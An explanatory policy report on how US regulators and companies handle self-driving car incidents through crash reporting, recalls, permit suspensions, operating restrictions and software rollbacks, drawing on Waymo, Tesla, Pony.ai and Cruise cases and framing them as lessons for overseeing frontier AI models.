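# Recalls, suspensions and rollbacks after self-driving car incidents, and what they imply for frontier AI models

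## Who can act when a self-driving car goes wrong?

In early November 2026, three driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, drove onto a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that road crews had closed for construction. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then halted freeway rides in the rest of the country. On 19 November it filed a federal recall for the same fault, before it had finished the repair (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

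All of this happened in little more than a week, but the order, the pause and the recall rest on different powers. California could act only within the state, while Waymo could act everywhere without outside approval. The recall legally required Waymo to fix its software, but a recall does not by itself take a car out of service. Developers of AI models, and the governments that oversee them, now face a similar choice between fixing, restricting and withdrawing a system that people already use, with much less law and experience to guide them.

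### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the system assists a human driver by steering and braking, and the human must watch the road constantly and correct it when necessary. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving while it is switched on, though a Level 3 car can still prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car needs no such person within its operational design domain (the roads, places, speeds, hours and weather it was designed for). If something fails, it must bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 car would have no such limits on where or when it could drive. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, and the hardware and software that drive them make up an automated driving system (ADS).

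The level of automation determines who is supposed to be watching the road. If a car on Autopilot hits a parked lorry, the driver should have seen it, and an investigator has to separate the driver's lapse from the weakness of a system that may have encouraged it. In a robotaxi, the passengers have no duty to watch the road, so the company that built and runs the system is responsible for seeing the lorry.

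The level also determines which agencies have authority over the company. The permit rules in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* cover Levels 3 to 5 and exclude any system that cannot drive without a human's active control or monitoring. So a company needs a DMV permit to run a robotaxi service but not to sell cars with Autopilot. With driver assistance, the state's main authority is over the human driver, through the driving licence. Federal recall law applies to both robotaxis and cars with driver assistance.

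### The federal agencies

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards in the United States. Makers certify that their vehicles meet these standards and can sell new models without the agency's approval, and the agency checks and enforces compliance afterwards. The standards were developed for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and they offer little help in judging whether software drives well. California's permit rules reflect this gap by requiring a company to certify that its automated driving system meets the federal standards, "if any", for the model year.

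NHTSA can act on defects. When a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the maker must declare a recall and provide a free remedy. Usually the maker files first, sometimes because the agency is already asking questions. In June 2026, for instance, NHTSA wrote to Waymo to acknowledge the company's own notice of an earlier recall, which covered 3,871 driving systems that might enter closed freeway construction zones. If a maker refuses, the agency can order a recall, but it has to reach a formal decision, give the maker a chance to answer, and be ready to defend the order in court. It cannot withdraw a federal driving permit in the meantime, because no such permit exists.

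This makes the federal route fairly slow to reach a recall decision. Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones around Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and seven more did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June, a little over eight weeks after the first of these incidents, based on the dates in The Washington Times (2026). Sending out new software can be much quicker. When Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, every affected car already had the update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

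A second federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and dangerous incidents to find their probable cause. It can make recommendations to companies, regulators and legislatures, but companies may decline them. It cannot order a recall, fine anyone or stop a service. Because the board does not have to decide whether a legal defect exists, it can examine the whole chain of events, including the role people played.

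NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary release that the board may still revise, describes an incident in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils. It then sent a query to remote assistance, whose human agents advise the car while it drives itself, on whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. NHTSA had opened its own inquiry into the school bus incidents in October 2025, and Waymo had filed its recall a month before the Austin incident. Both agencies are examining the same behaviour, but only NHTSA can compel a remedy.

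### California's permits

States may not set vehicle standards that compete with federal ones, but they have always decided who may drive on their roads. California treats an automated driving system a little like a driver. The cars need the DMV's permission to use public roads, and the DMV can withdraw it.

To get a deployment permit for ordinary-sized cars, a company must test for at least 50,000 miles on public roads in the conditions where it means to operate. It must also describe a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. As with federal self-certification, much of the application consists of the company's own certifications, but a state official reads them before the cars go into service and may ask for more or bring in outside experts. The company also signs under penalty of perjury and can lose its permit immediately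 for misrepresenting safety information.

To approve a system, the DMV must be satisfied that it does not pose an "unreasonable risk". The regulations do not define that phrase, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out, so the DMV has a lot of discretion. It can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when it wrote the rules, but a company cannot know in advance exactly how many bad incidents are too many.

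On most grounds, the DMV must give 30 days' written notice before it suspends or revokes a permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. A company that objects to an immediate order has five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force while the company waits. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or someone the director appoints from the DMV's staff, so the DMV reviews its own order, at least at the first stage.

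Until April 2026, the department's only formal options were to suspend a permit, revoke it or leave it alone. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, that the department had acted against by June of that year. The new rules added operating restrictions, which limit one part of a service and leave the rest running. Waymo's freeway order is one such restriction, and the company's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

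A second state body, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides. It focuses on issues such as how riders get help, how the company deals with harassment in shared cars, and what happens when a child gets in alone. The commission requires a valid DMV permit, so a company that loses that permit can no longer charge for rides. The CPUC can also hold back paid service while the cars remain legal on the road, as it did in effect with Waymo's latest expansion. The DMV approved the new areas in November 2025, but Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026 and didn't receive approval until August.

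Cities have very little say. During that last application, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, and asked for local control over where they operate. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a policy question for a general rulemaking. The one narrow exception is that, since the 2026 rules, local emergency officials can mark out an area around a fire or a crime scene, and a robotaxi company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

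A state can use these powers only within its own borders. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo chose to do this, and California has no power to decide when those rides resume.

### The measures compared

The table lists the five most common measures. The entries on suspension and restriction follow California's rules, because other states give their agencies different powers.

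| Measure | Who starts it | How fast it can act | What stops | Who decides that it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Report:** an account of a crash or failure that a company owes a regulator | The company, under federal or state rules | Days for a serious crash, longer for minor ones | Nothing | The regulator, which can close the matter or investigate |
| **Recall:** a maker's formal declaration of a safety defect, with a free remedy | Usually the maker; NHTSA can order one | Often weeks or months to decide; a software fix can then go out quickly | The faulty behaviour, if the remedy works; the cars usually stay in service | The maker completes the remedy; NHTSA can investigate whether it was adequate |
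| **Suspension:** an order that stops a company's permitted operations | The DMV | At once for an imminent hazard; 30 days' notice on most other grounds | Everything the permit allowed | The DMV, once the company has satisfied it that the problem is fixed |
| **Operating restriction:** a limit on part of a service | The DMV, or the company by choice | At once for an imminent hazard, or whenever the company chooses | Certain roads, areas, hours or weather, or part of the fleet | The DMV if it gave the order; otherwise the company |
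| **Rollback:** a return to an earlier software version | The company | As fast as it can load the old version onto its cars | The new version; service can continue on the old one | The company, when it releases a replacement |

A single problem can set off several of these at once, and they can overlap. While Waymo works on a permanent fix for the problem with closed freeway lanes, its interim remedy under the November recall is to keep the cars off freeways, which the DMV had also ordered in California. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. California's rules allow the DMV to suspend vehicles immediately when their automated driving system is under an open recall, so it could have gone much further than keeping them off freeways. Waymo also had no finished remedy when it recalled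 its cars in spring 2026 over flooded roads. NHTSA noted that the company had tightened its weather limits as a stopgap, and told it to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

A company can roll back its cars' software without a regulator. California requires DMV approval for certain changes, including driving on a new type of road, entering a new area, raising top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or adding a new vehicle model. A new software version needs approval only if it brings one of those changes, so a company can otherwise replace the driving software across its whole fleet, and put the old version back, without asking first. It remains answerable afterwards if either version turns out to be defective.

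### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. How much control its developer keeps after release depends mainly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud partner controls. ChatGPT users, for example, send requests to such machines and receive answers without ever having a copy of the model, so OpenAI can change it, limit it, restore an older version or shut it off for everyone. Waymo has much the same control over its fleet, which it owns and updates wirelessly. An open-weight model, such as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, copy and run. Its developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but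 cannot change or remove the copies already on other people's machines.

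## How do regulators find out that something happened?

Until June 2021, no federal rule required companies to tell NHTSA about crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The agency learned of them from news stories, police and other local officials, or companies that volunteered the information, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It had no routine way to tell whether a company had few known crashes because it drove safely or because it didn't report them.

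NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) requires named companies to report certain crashes soon after learning of them. These reports are now one of the agency's main sources on possible defects. But self-driving cars can also cause serious problems without crashing, and regulators still learn about many of these from journalists and residents.

### Who must report, and which crashes count

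The order relies on a vehicle safety law that lets NHTSA demand reports from any person or company, but it binds only the companies that the agency has named and served with a copy. There were 108 of them at the start (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021) and 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia and Mobileye. Private owners don't have to report crashes, so when someone crashes their own car with driver assistance switched on, the carmaker is responsible for reporting it once it hears about the crash.

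NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which contains the current rules, defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The self-driving car doesn't have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes abruptly and the driver behind swerves into a fence, that counts as a crash when someone alleges that the braking contributed.

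The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. This window covers cases where the system hands control back, or the driver takes over, moments before a collision. NHTSA says it also allows for confusion over whether the human or the car was driving.

A company's deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day it has notice of the crash. Notice can come from a news story, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or data sent by the car, and the company cannot delay its report until it has verified the facts. The deadline depends on the harm and the type of system.

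| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five calendar days | Five calendar days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the harms above | Five calendar days | No report |
| Lesser crash with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
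| Lesser crash with damage of $1,000 or less, in which the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Lesser crash with damage of $1,000 or less, in which another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| No physical impact | No report | No report |

NHTSA requires more reporting for automated driving because no human shares the task. If a company later learns material new information about a serious crash, such as that an injury was worse than first reported, it must update its report by the middle of the following month. A company that reports late, untruthfully or incompletely, as General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise did after a crash in October 2023, risks a fine of as much as $27,874 a day for each violation, though the total for a related series cannot exceed about $139 million.

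NHTSA removes personal details from the reports and publishes them on its website, with monthly updates. Companies may ask the agency to withhold three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. They must justify each request, and the agency can refuse. These are the items an outsider would most want to see. If a company has redacted the version, for example, a researcher can't use the reports to check whether a software update stopped a certain kind of crash.

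### The amendments of 2021, 2023 and 2025

NHTSA has revised the order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2021) took effect on 12 August 2021. It moved filing to an online portal but did not change the reporting criteria, and companies still had to report the most serious crashes within 24 hours. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2023) followed on 15 May 2023. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), it combined changes that the industry had originally sought and NHTSA had informally agreed to with procedures that companies already had to follow in practice.

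The third amendment, dated 24 April 2025 and effective from 16 June that year, cut much more. It abolished the one-day deadline and introduced the $1,000 threshold. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, update reports on a fixed schedule when nothing has changed, or duplicate a report that another company has already made. The programme itself remained, although one of Donald Trump's transition teams had recommended scrapping it, according to a Reuters story cited in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025).

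This third version is in force as of December 2026. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, responds to public comments on the order and keeps it in its current form. At the end of July, the agency still described the third amendment as the most recent. The reporting duty lasts three years from the date of issue, until April 2028.

### Crash totals without miles

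Between mid-June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance. Autonomous vehicle companies reported 927 crashes in the twelve months before June 2026, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly. The paper's totals since 2021 include two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 involved minor injuries and seven serious ones. The crashes are concentrated in California (1,352), Arizona (435) and Texas (237).

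None of these figures shows how safe the cars are, because none accounts for how far they drove. If a company has ten crashes in a million miles one year and fifteen in two million miles the next, its total rises by half but its crash rate falls by a quarter. Robotaxi fleets are growing fast enough for this to matter. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated the number of Waymo cars concerned at 2,000, while the company's freeway recall of November 2026 covered 4,488. Waymo's crash count could double over such a period without its cars driving any worse.

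Comparing automated driving with driver assistance is even harder, because the 517 crashes include minor ones that companies don't have to report for driver assistance, and the two kinds of car cover different distances on different roads. When it first released the data, NHTSA warned that makers whose cars send back data wirelessly can report crashes more fully and quickly. A maker that has to wait for customers to complain will hear of fewer crashes, so its cars may look safer than they are.

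The data also contain errors. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. The agency's own researchers use the reports cautiously. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) analysed 1,493 unique crashes by what the vehicles were doing beforehand. In another presentation based on the reports, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, Espeland (2026) said that "no safety claims are being made".

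NHTSA could fix the largest gap by asking for mileage, but in May 2026 it declined to. It sees the order as an early warning of possible defects and says the programme is not currently designed for like-for-like comparisons between technologies. If a report looks worrying, the agency can ask for the mileage when it follows up. This is a reasonable way to look for defects, since one bad crash can justify an inquiry however far the fleet has driven. But the public, and states deciding whether to admit more robotaxis, cannot calculate a crash rate from the federal data.

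### Misbehaviour without a crash

A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus breaks the law and endangers children, but the company does not have to report it under the order if the car touches nothing and causes no collision. The same reporting rule applies to a car that stalls in traffic. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one of those calls was on hold for 53 minutes.

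Before 2026, the California DMV learned of stalled self-driving cars only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transportation authority had argued in 2023 that even its emergency call records captured only a fraction of the stalls, because most reported stalls happened late at night, when few people were around, and many witnesses would not think to call 911. Stalled cars can also delay fire engines and ambulances. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA spoke of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

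Two federal investigations of Waymo show that how regulators learn of an incident depends heavily on whether there was a collision. NHTSA opened the first, PE25013, on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about a Waymo car that had driven around a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. Its opening file lists one incident and no crashes. Based on talks with Waymo and the roughly two million miles its cars were driving each week, the agency judged the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents to be "high", but it had no reports from which to count them.

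The second investigation, PE26001, began with a mandatory report. A Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, and the company told NHTSA that day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo filed its formal report on 28 January, the last day allowed, and NHTSA opened its investigation the same day. That was five days after the collision, compared with 25 days in the school bus case.

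Part of that difference probably reflects the seriousness of hitting a child, and Waymo's early call also helped. But the order guaranteed that NHTSA would hear about the child even without press coverage, and it gave no such guarantee for the school bus. The reports do lead to action when they arrive. NHTSA says its contacts with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

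### Can the press fill the gap?

If journalists can expose a problem that no company had to report, a large enough collection of news stories might substitute for mandatory records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on self-driving cars. It compared the timing of 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection drawn largely from press coverage, with the timing of the collision reports that companies must send to the California DMV.

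The monthly counts in the two records were barely related. The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers then ran an algorithm that looks for dates on which the level or trend of a series shifts. It found five shifts in the California DMV's collision record and three in the press-based database, and only two of them matched, in February 2021 and November 2024. Someone relying on the press would have missed the DMV record's shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, which the researchers link to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise.

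These results probably overstate how poor press coverage is, because the two records don't cover the same cars. The database is not limited to California, and it appears to have included Teslas with a human driver supervising, since the researchers remove these only later in their analysis. The DMV record is also less complete than a "ground truth" should be, because until 2026 only companies with testing permits had to report crashes, although those with deployment permits reported theirs anyway. The paper also gives the overlap between the records as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. The match between the records is so weak that the main finding probably still holds, but the exact figures are less reliable.

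From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the number per million autonomous miles drifted downwards. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that growing fleets, rather than worsening safety, explain how many incidents occur. But their evidence for a real decline in the rate is weak. If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). Nobody could have tested for a decline without the mileage data that California collects. Reporting duties for AI developers are newer and narrower, and the researchers know of no kind of AI system besides self-driving cars that has both a mandatory incident record and a measure of how much people use it.

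### California's new reports

California has also changed what companies must report. Under its earlier rules, companies testing autonomous vehicles had to send the DMV an annual report of their mileage and their disengagements, which were times when the technology failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. The figures were hard to interpret because a nervous test driver could take over more often than a relaxed one in an identical car. Companies also no longer had to report these figures once they had moved from testing to a deployment permit.

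The April 2026 rules replace disengagement reports with more specific ones. A company must now report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and a human has to retrieve it or drive it away, either at the scene or remotely. The report must include how long the car stood there, what the company tried first, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. It must also include whether several of the company's cars got stuck at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut. This duty covers both testing and commercial service.

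Companies must report hard braking if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (nearly 7 miles per hour) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Companies must give the location and the kind of object that seems to have triggered the braking. The rule is meant to identify cars that brake for no good reason and get hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022. But the rule applies only to vehicles on testing permits, so it doesn't cover hard braking by robotaxis in ordinary commercial service.

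Companies must also report system failures that force a test driver to take over, which keeps the most useful part of the old disengagement data and leaves out takeovers made out of caution. They must now file crash reports in the federal format during both testing and deployment, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. They must also report total miles, which NHTSA declined to require, so California will be able to calculate crashes per mile.

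A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can also issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, so if a company fails to forward a notice, the department may never find out. According to the California State Assembly paper, the rules set no specific penalty for receiving a notice. It is too early to judge how well any of this works, because the state is phasing in some of the rules, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

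### How much should companies have to report?

Companies mainly complain that reporting takes time and often yields little. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, disputed NHTSA's estimates of the work involved and asked for five business days to report instead of five calendar days. The agency refused because companies can file early and add details later. It also rejected a proposal to exempt driver-assistance systems, because reports about them had informed many investigations.

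NHTSA accepts much of the industry's case. It has found that minor bumps rarely led to any follow-up, and that staff who spend less time on them can spend more on serious crashes. It estimates the total work under the current order at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Divided among the roughly 110 companies it expects to cover, that is about 175 hours each, or a little over a month of one employee's time. Companies with many crashes have more work because they file far more reports. Even so, the reporting seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle to running a robotaxi service.

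Safety groups reply that regulators still receive too little information. Consumer Reports objected that the 2025 version of the order no longer required some reports and did not meaningfully address underreporting. Consumer Reports (2026) also commented on the order's renewal, and NHTSA lists it among the commenters concerned about the definitions of "crash" and "notice". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, stressed in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. Other commenters wanted companies to report near misses or have their submissions independently checked. NHTSA replied that including near misses would add to the reporting burden and that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. It prefers to compare companies' reports with police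 records, complaints and news stories.

The industry has a good case for dropping duplicate reports and empty monthly ones, which gave NHTSA almost no information, but a weaker case for dropping minor crashes. A robotaxi that brakes without reason may be hit lightly from behind several times, with each crash causing less than $1,000 of damage. Since 2025, none of these crashes has to appear in the federal data unless it causes one of the more serious harms. An investigator can learn very little from one such crash, but thirty in the same city might reveal a fault before it injures anyone.

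NHTSA is drafting a proposal to write the order into its permanent regulations, which would give both sides another chance to argue over what companies must report. The reporting duty would also be harder to abolish, because the current order expires in 2028 unless the agency renews it, whereas repealing a regulation would normally require a formal proposal and public comment.

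## How does a recall work when the product is software?

A manufacturer must fix a fault once it or NHTSA decides that the fault is a safety defect, but a crash report alone does not create that duty. The recall process exists to reach that decision and then get the repair to every vehicle. Congress created the process in the 1960s, when owners were notified by letter and had to take their cars to a garage. Today a robotaxi company may update its whole fleet before it files the recall.

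### From the first evidence to a decision

NHTSA's defect investigators draw on drivers' complaints, manufacturers' records of injuries and warranty claims, lawsuits, news stories and the crash reports that companies file under the Standing General Order. They consider both how badly a fault could hurt people and how often it occurs. NHTSA's public guide to the procedure, *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), includes a sample grid with five levels of frequency. A fault that could kill someone and gives the driver little or no warning falls in the red zone from the second level up, while a fault that causes only minor injuries stays outside it at every level.

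If the risk looks serious, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It publishes a summary of the suspected problem, sends the maker detailed questions and analyses the answers. In *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), for example, NHTSA opened an evaluation of Waymo on 13 May 2024 because of 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, none of which had injured anyone. It sent Waymo its first questions ten days later and followed with *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) on 11 June.

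If the manufacturer's answers leave too many questions unresolved, NHTSA can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which its staff may test vehicles or question other manufacturers about similar products. Older NHTSA slides list targets of four months for a preliminary evaluation and twelve for an engineering analysis. The Waymo case took 14 months without going beyond a preliminary evaluation.

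If the investigators find a defect and the maker still hasn't acted, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall. NHTSA's last step is a formal order, and the Justice Department can go to court to compel a recall. Few cases get that far. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but needed only 88 formal investigations, often because makers agreed to a recall while still discussing the data with the agency.

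### What is a safety defect?

Under federal law, a defect is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. In enforcement guidance on automated technology, NHTSA (2016) explained how it applies this test to self-driving cars and said that it counts software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment. A company that writes driving software therefore has the same duty to declare defects as a company that makes brakes.

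NHTSA can show that a defect exists from the performance record, without finding the cause, if there have been a "significant number of failures" in normal use. Courts take that to mean more than a trivial number. If engineers do know the cause, a defect can exist before anything has failed on the road. This flexibility suits driving software, because a company may see that its cars handle a situation badly without being able to identify one faulty line of code.

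To find a risk unreasonable, NHTSA usually has to expect more than a negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. For a very dangerous fault, fewer are enough. In a 1977 case about General Motors carburettors that could cause engine fires, a federal appeals court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be too many. NHTSA may also treat any defect that causes a loss of control as safety-related, however few accidents it is likely to cause.

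The law sets no numerical threshold, which leaves plenty of room for argument about rare, low-speed collisions. The test applies to a particular fault, so even if a company's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers overall, they can still have a defect that their maker could reasonably remove.

### What must the maker file?

A maker must notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew or should have known of a safety defect. The notice, called a Part 573 report after the relevant federal regulation, must describe the defect and its risk, identify the affected vehicles, explain how and when the maker discovered the problem, and set out a remedy. The maker writes the report, and NHTSA checks it for completeness and publishes it.

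The maker must write to owners within 60 days. If the remedy isn't ready by then, it must write again when it is. The law doesn't require owners to have the repair done, so the maker also sends NHTSA quarterly reports on how many vehicles it has fixed. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, normally requires six reports, but NHTSA can set a different number. It told Waymo to file eight after a May 2025 recall, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025).

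These completion figures measure how many vehicles have received the remedy, but not whether it works. NHTSA can open a recall query if it doubts that a remedy is adequate or that the maker has notified owners properly. It can also investigate whether the maker filed on time.

### What makes a recall "voluntary"?

Companies usually call their recalls voluntary, which is true in the narrow sense that NHTSA has not ordered them. NHTSA uses the term "influenced recall" for one that a maker files at the agency's urging during or after an investigation.

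NHTSA sometimes urges a company directly to issue a recall. On 25 January 2023 it told Tesla about its concerns over how Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, behaved in four kinds of road situation, and asked the company to file a recall notice. They met several times over the following days, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*. Waymo discussed two collisions with NHTSA five times before it filed its first recall in February 2024, which it described as voluntary.

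Both sides have reasons to settle. NHTSA avoids a formal proceeding and a possible court case, which could take years. The maker avoids a public fight about safety and gets to describe the defect in its own words. The agency's power to order a recall still matters, because a company that refuses to file could face such an order.

### Can a company just send out a patch?

In September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars an update without filing a recall. The update helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark, warn the driver and adjust the car's speed. At the time, NHTSA was investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes.

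On 12 October NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla. The agency explained that any maker that sends an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice on time. It asked which incidents had led to the update, which cars had received it, and whether Tesla intended to file a recall. If not, Tesla had to give its technical or legal reasons. Failure to answer could cost Tesla up to $22,992 a day, with a maximum of about $115 million.

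For each crash under investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the crash's timing or outcome. If Tesla said the update would have prevented some of the crashes, it would struggle to present it as an ordinary improvement. CBS News reported that Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said NHTSA clearly wanted a recall. The agency did not rule in the letter that the update had fixed a defect, and Tesla did not recall Autopilot until December 2023.

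The recall duty does not cover every update. Driving software changes constantly, and almost any improvement means the previous version did something worse. If each one required a recall, the important notices would get lost among trivial ones, and some companies might put off useful changes to avoid the publicity. But the company first decides whether a change is an improvement or a repair of a defect, and it has an obvious interest in calling it an improvement. NHTSA opened that decision to challenge when it asked Tesla for its reasons.

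### Pony.ai's rounding error

On 28 October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a self-driving start-up, turned right in Fremont, California, and hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), the company traced the crash to a diagnostic check in its software.

The check looked for mismatches in the car's location data. Computers store many fractions only approximately, so two calculations that should give the same position can differ slightly in their last digits. These differences are normally harmless, but in a rare combination of conditions, the check treated one as a real mismatch and shut down the automated driving system while the car was moving. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into the sign.

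Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected cars the next day. On 19 November, three weeks after the repair, California's DMV told the company that it was "suspending its driverless testing permit, effective immediately", according to the statement in the South China Morning Post. It was the first such permit the department had suspended. Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021) said it was unclear which aspect of the crash had prompted the decision, since accidents during such tests were not uncommon.

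The California State Assembly paper, quoting an earlier research report, states that the DMV "swiftly revoked" Cruise's permit, but the DMV suspended it. The DMV can lift a suspension, although it sets no fixed length for one (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*), whereas a revocation takes the permit away. The mistake probably comes from a separate case in May 2022, when the DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers after finding numerous violations on those drivers' records (UPI, 2022). The Assembly paper swaps the two terms, calling the Pony.ai revocation a suspension.

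NHTSA took longer than the state. On 24 February 2022 it told Pony.ai that it believed the system had a safety defect and asked for a Part 573 report. The company filed one on 3 March, four months after it had fixed the code. This was the first recall of an automated driving system, according to *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software* (Hope, 2022).

Pony.ai stressed in its filing that it had never sold the system, used it commercially or taken it outside California. It could perhaps have used those facts to dispute NHTSA's authority, but it filed the recall anyway. A single crash without injuries was enough for a recall, which is consistent with the agency's 2016 guidance. The engineers knew the exact cause, and a driving system shutting off in a moving car is a clear loss of control.

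### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's "rolling stop" feature led to a recall even though it worked as its designers intended, unlike Pony.ai's software, which shut down in a way its engineers never meant it to. The feature let a car pass through an intersection where every road has a stop sign without coming to a complete stop. Tesla had released it in October 2020 to a limited group of drivers using Full Self-Driving Beta.

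The car came to a full stop unless it met all seven conditions Tesla had set, which are listed in the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to have the function enabled, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour. It also had to have good visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road at the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

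NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function. Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles the day after the second meeting and filed the recall a week later. It knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with the function. The remedy was an over-the-air update that disabled it.

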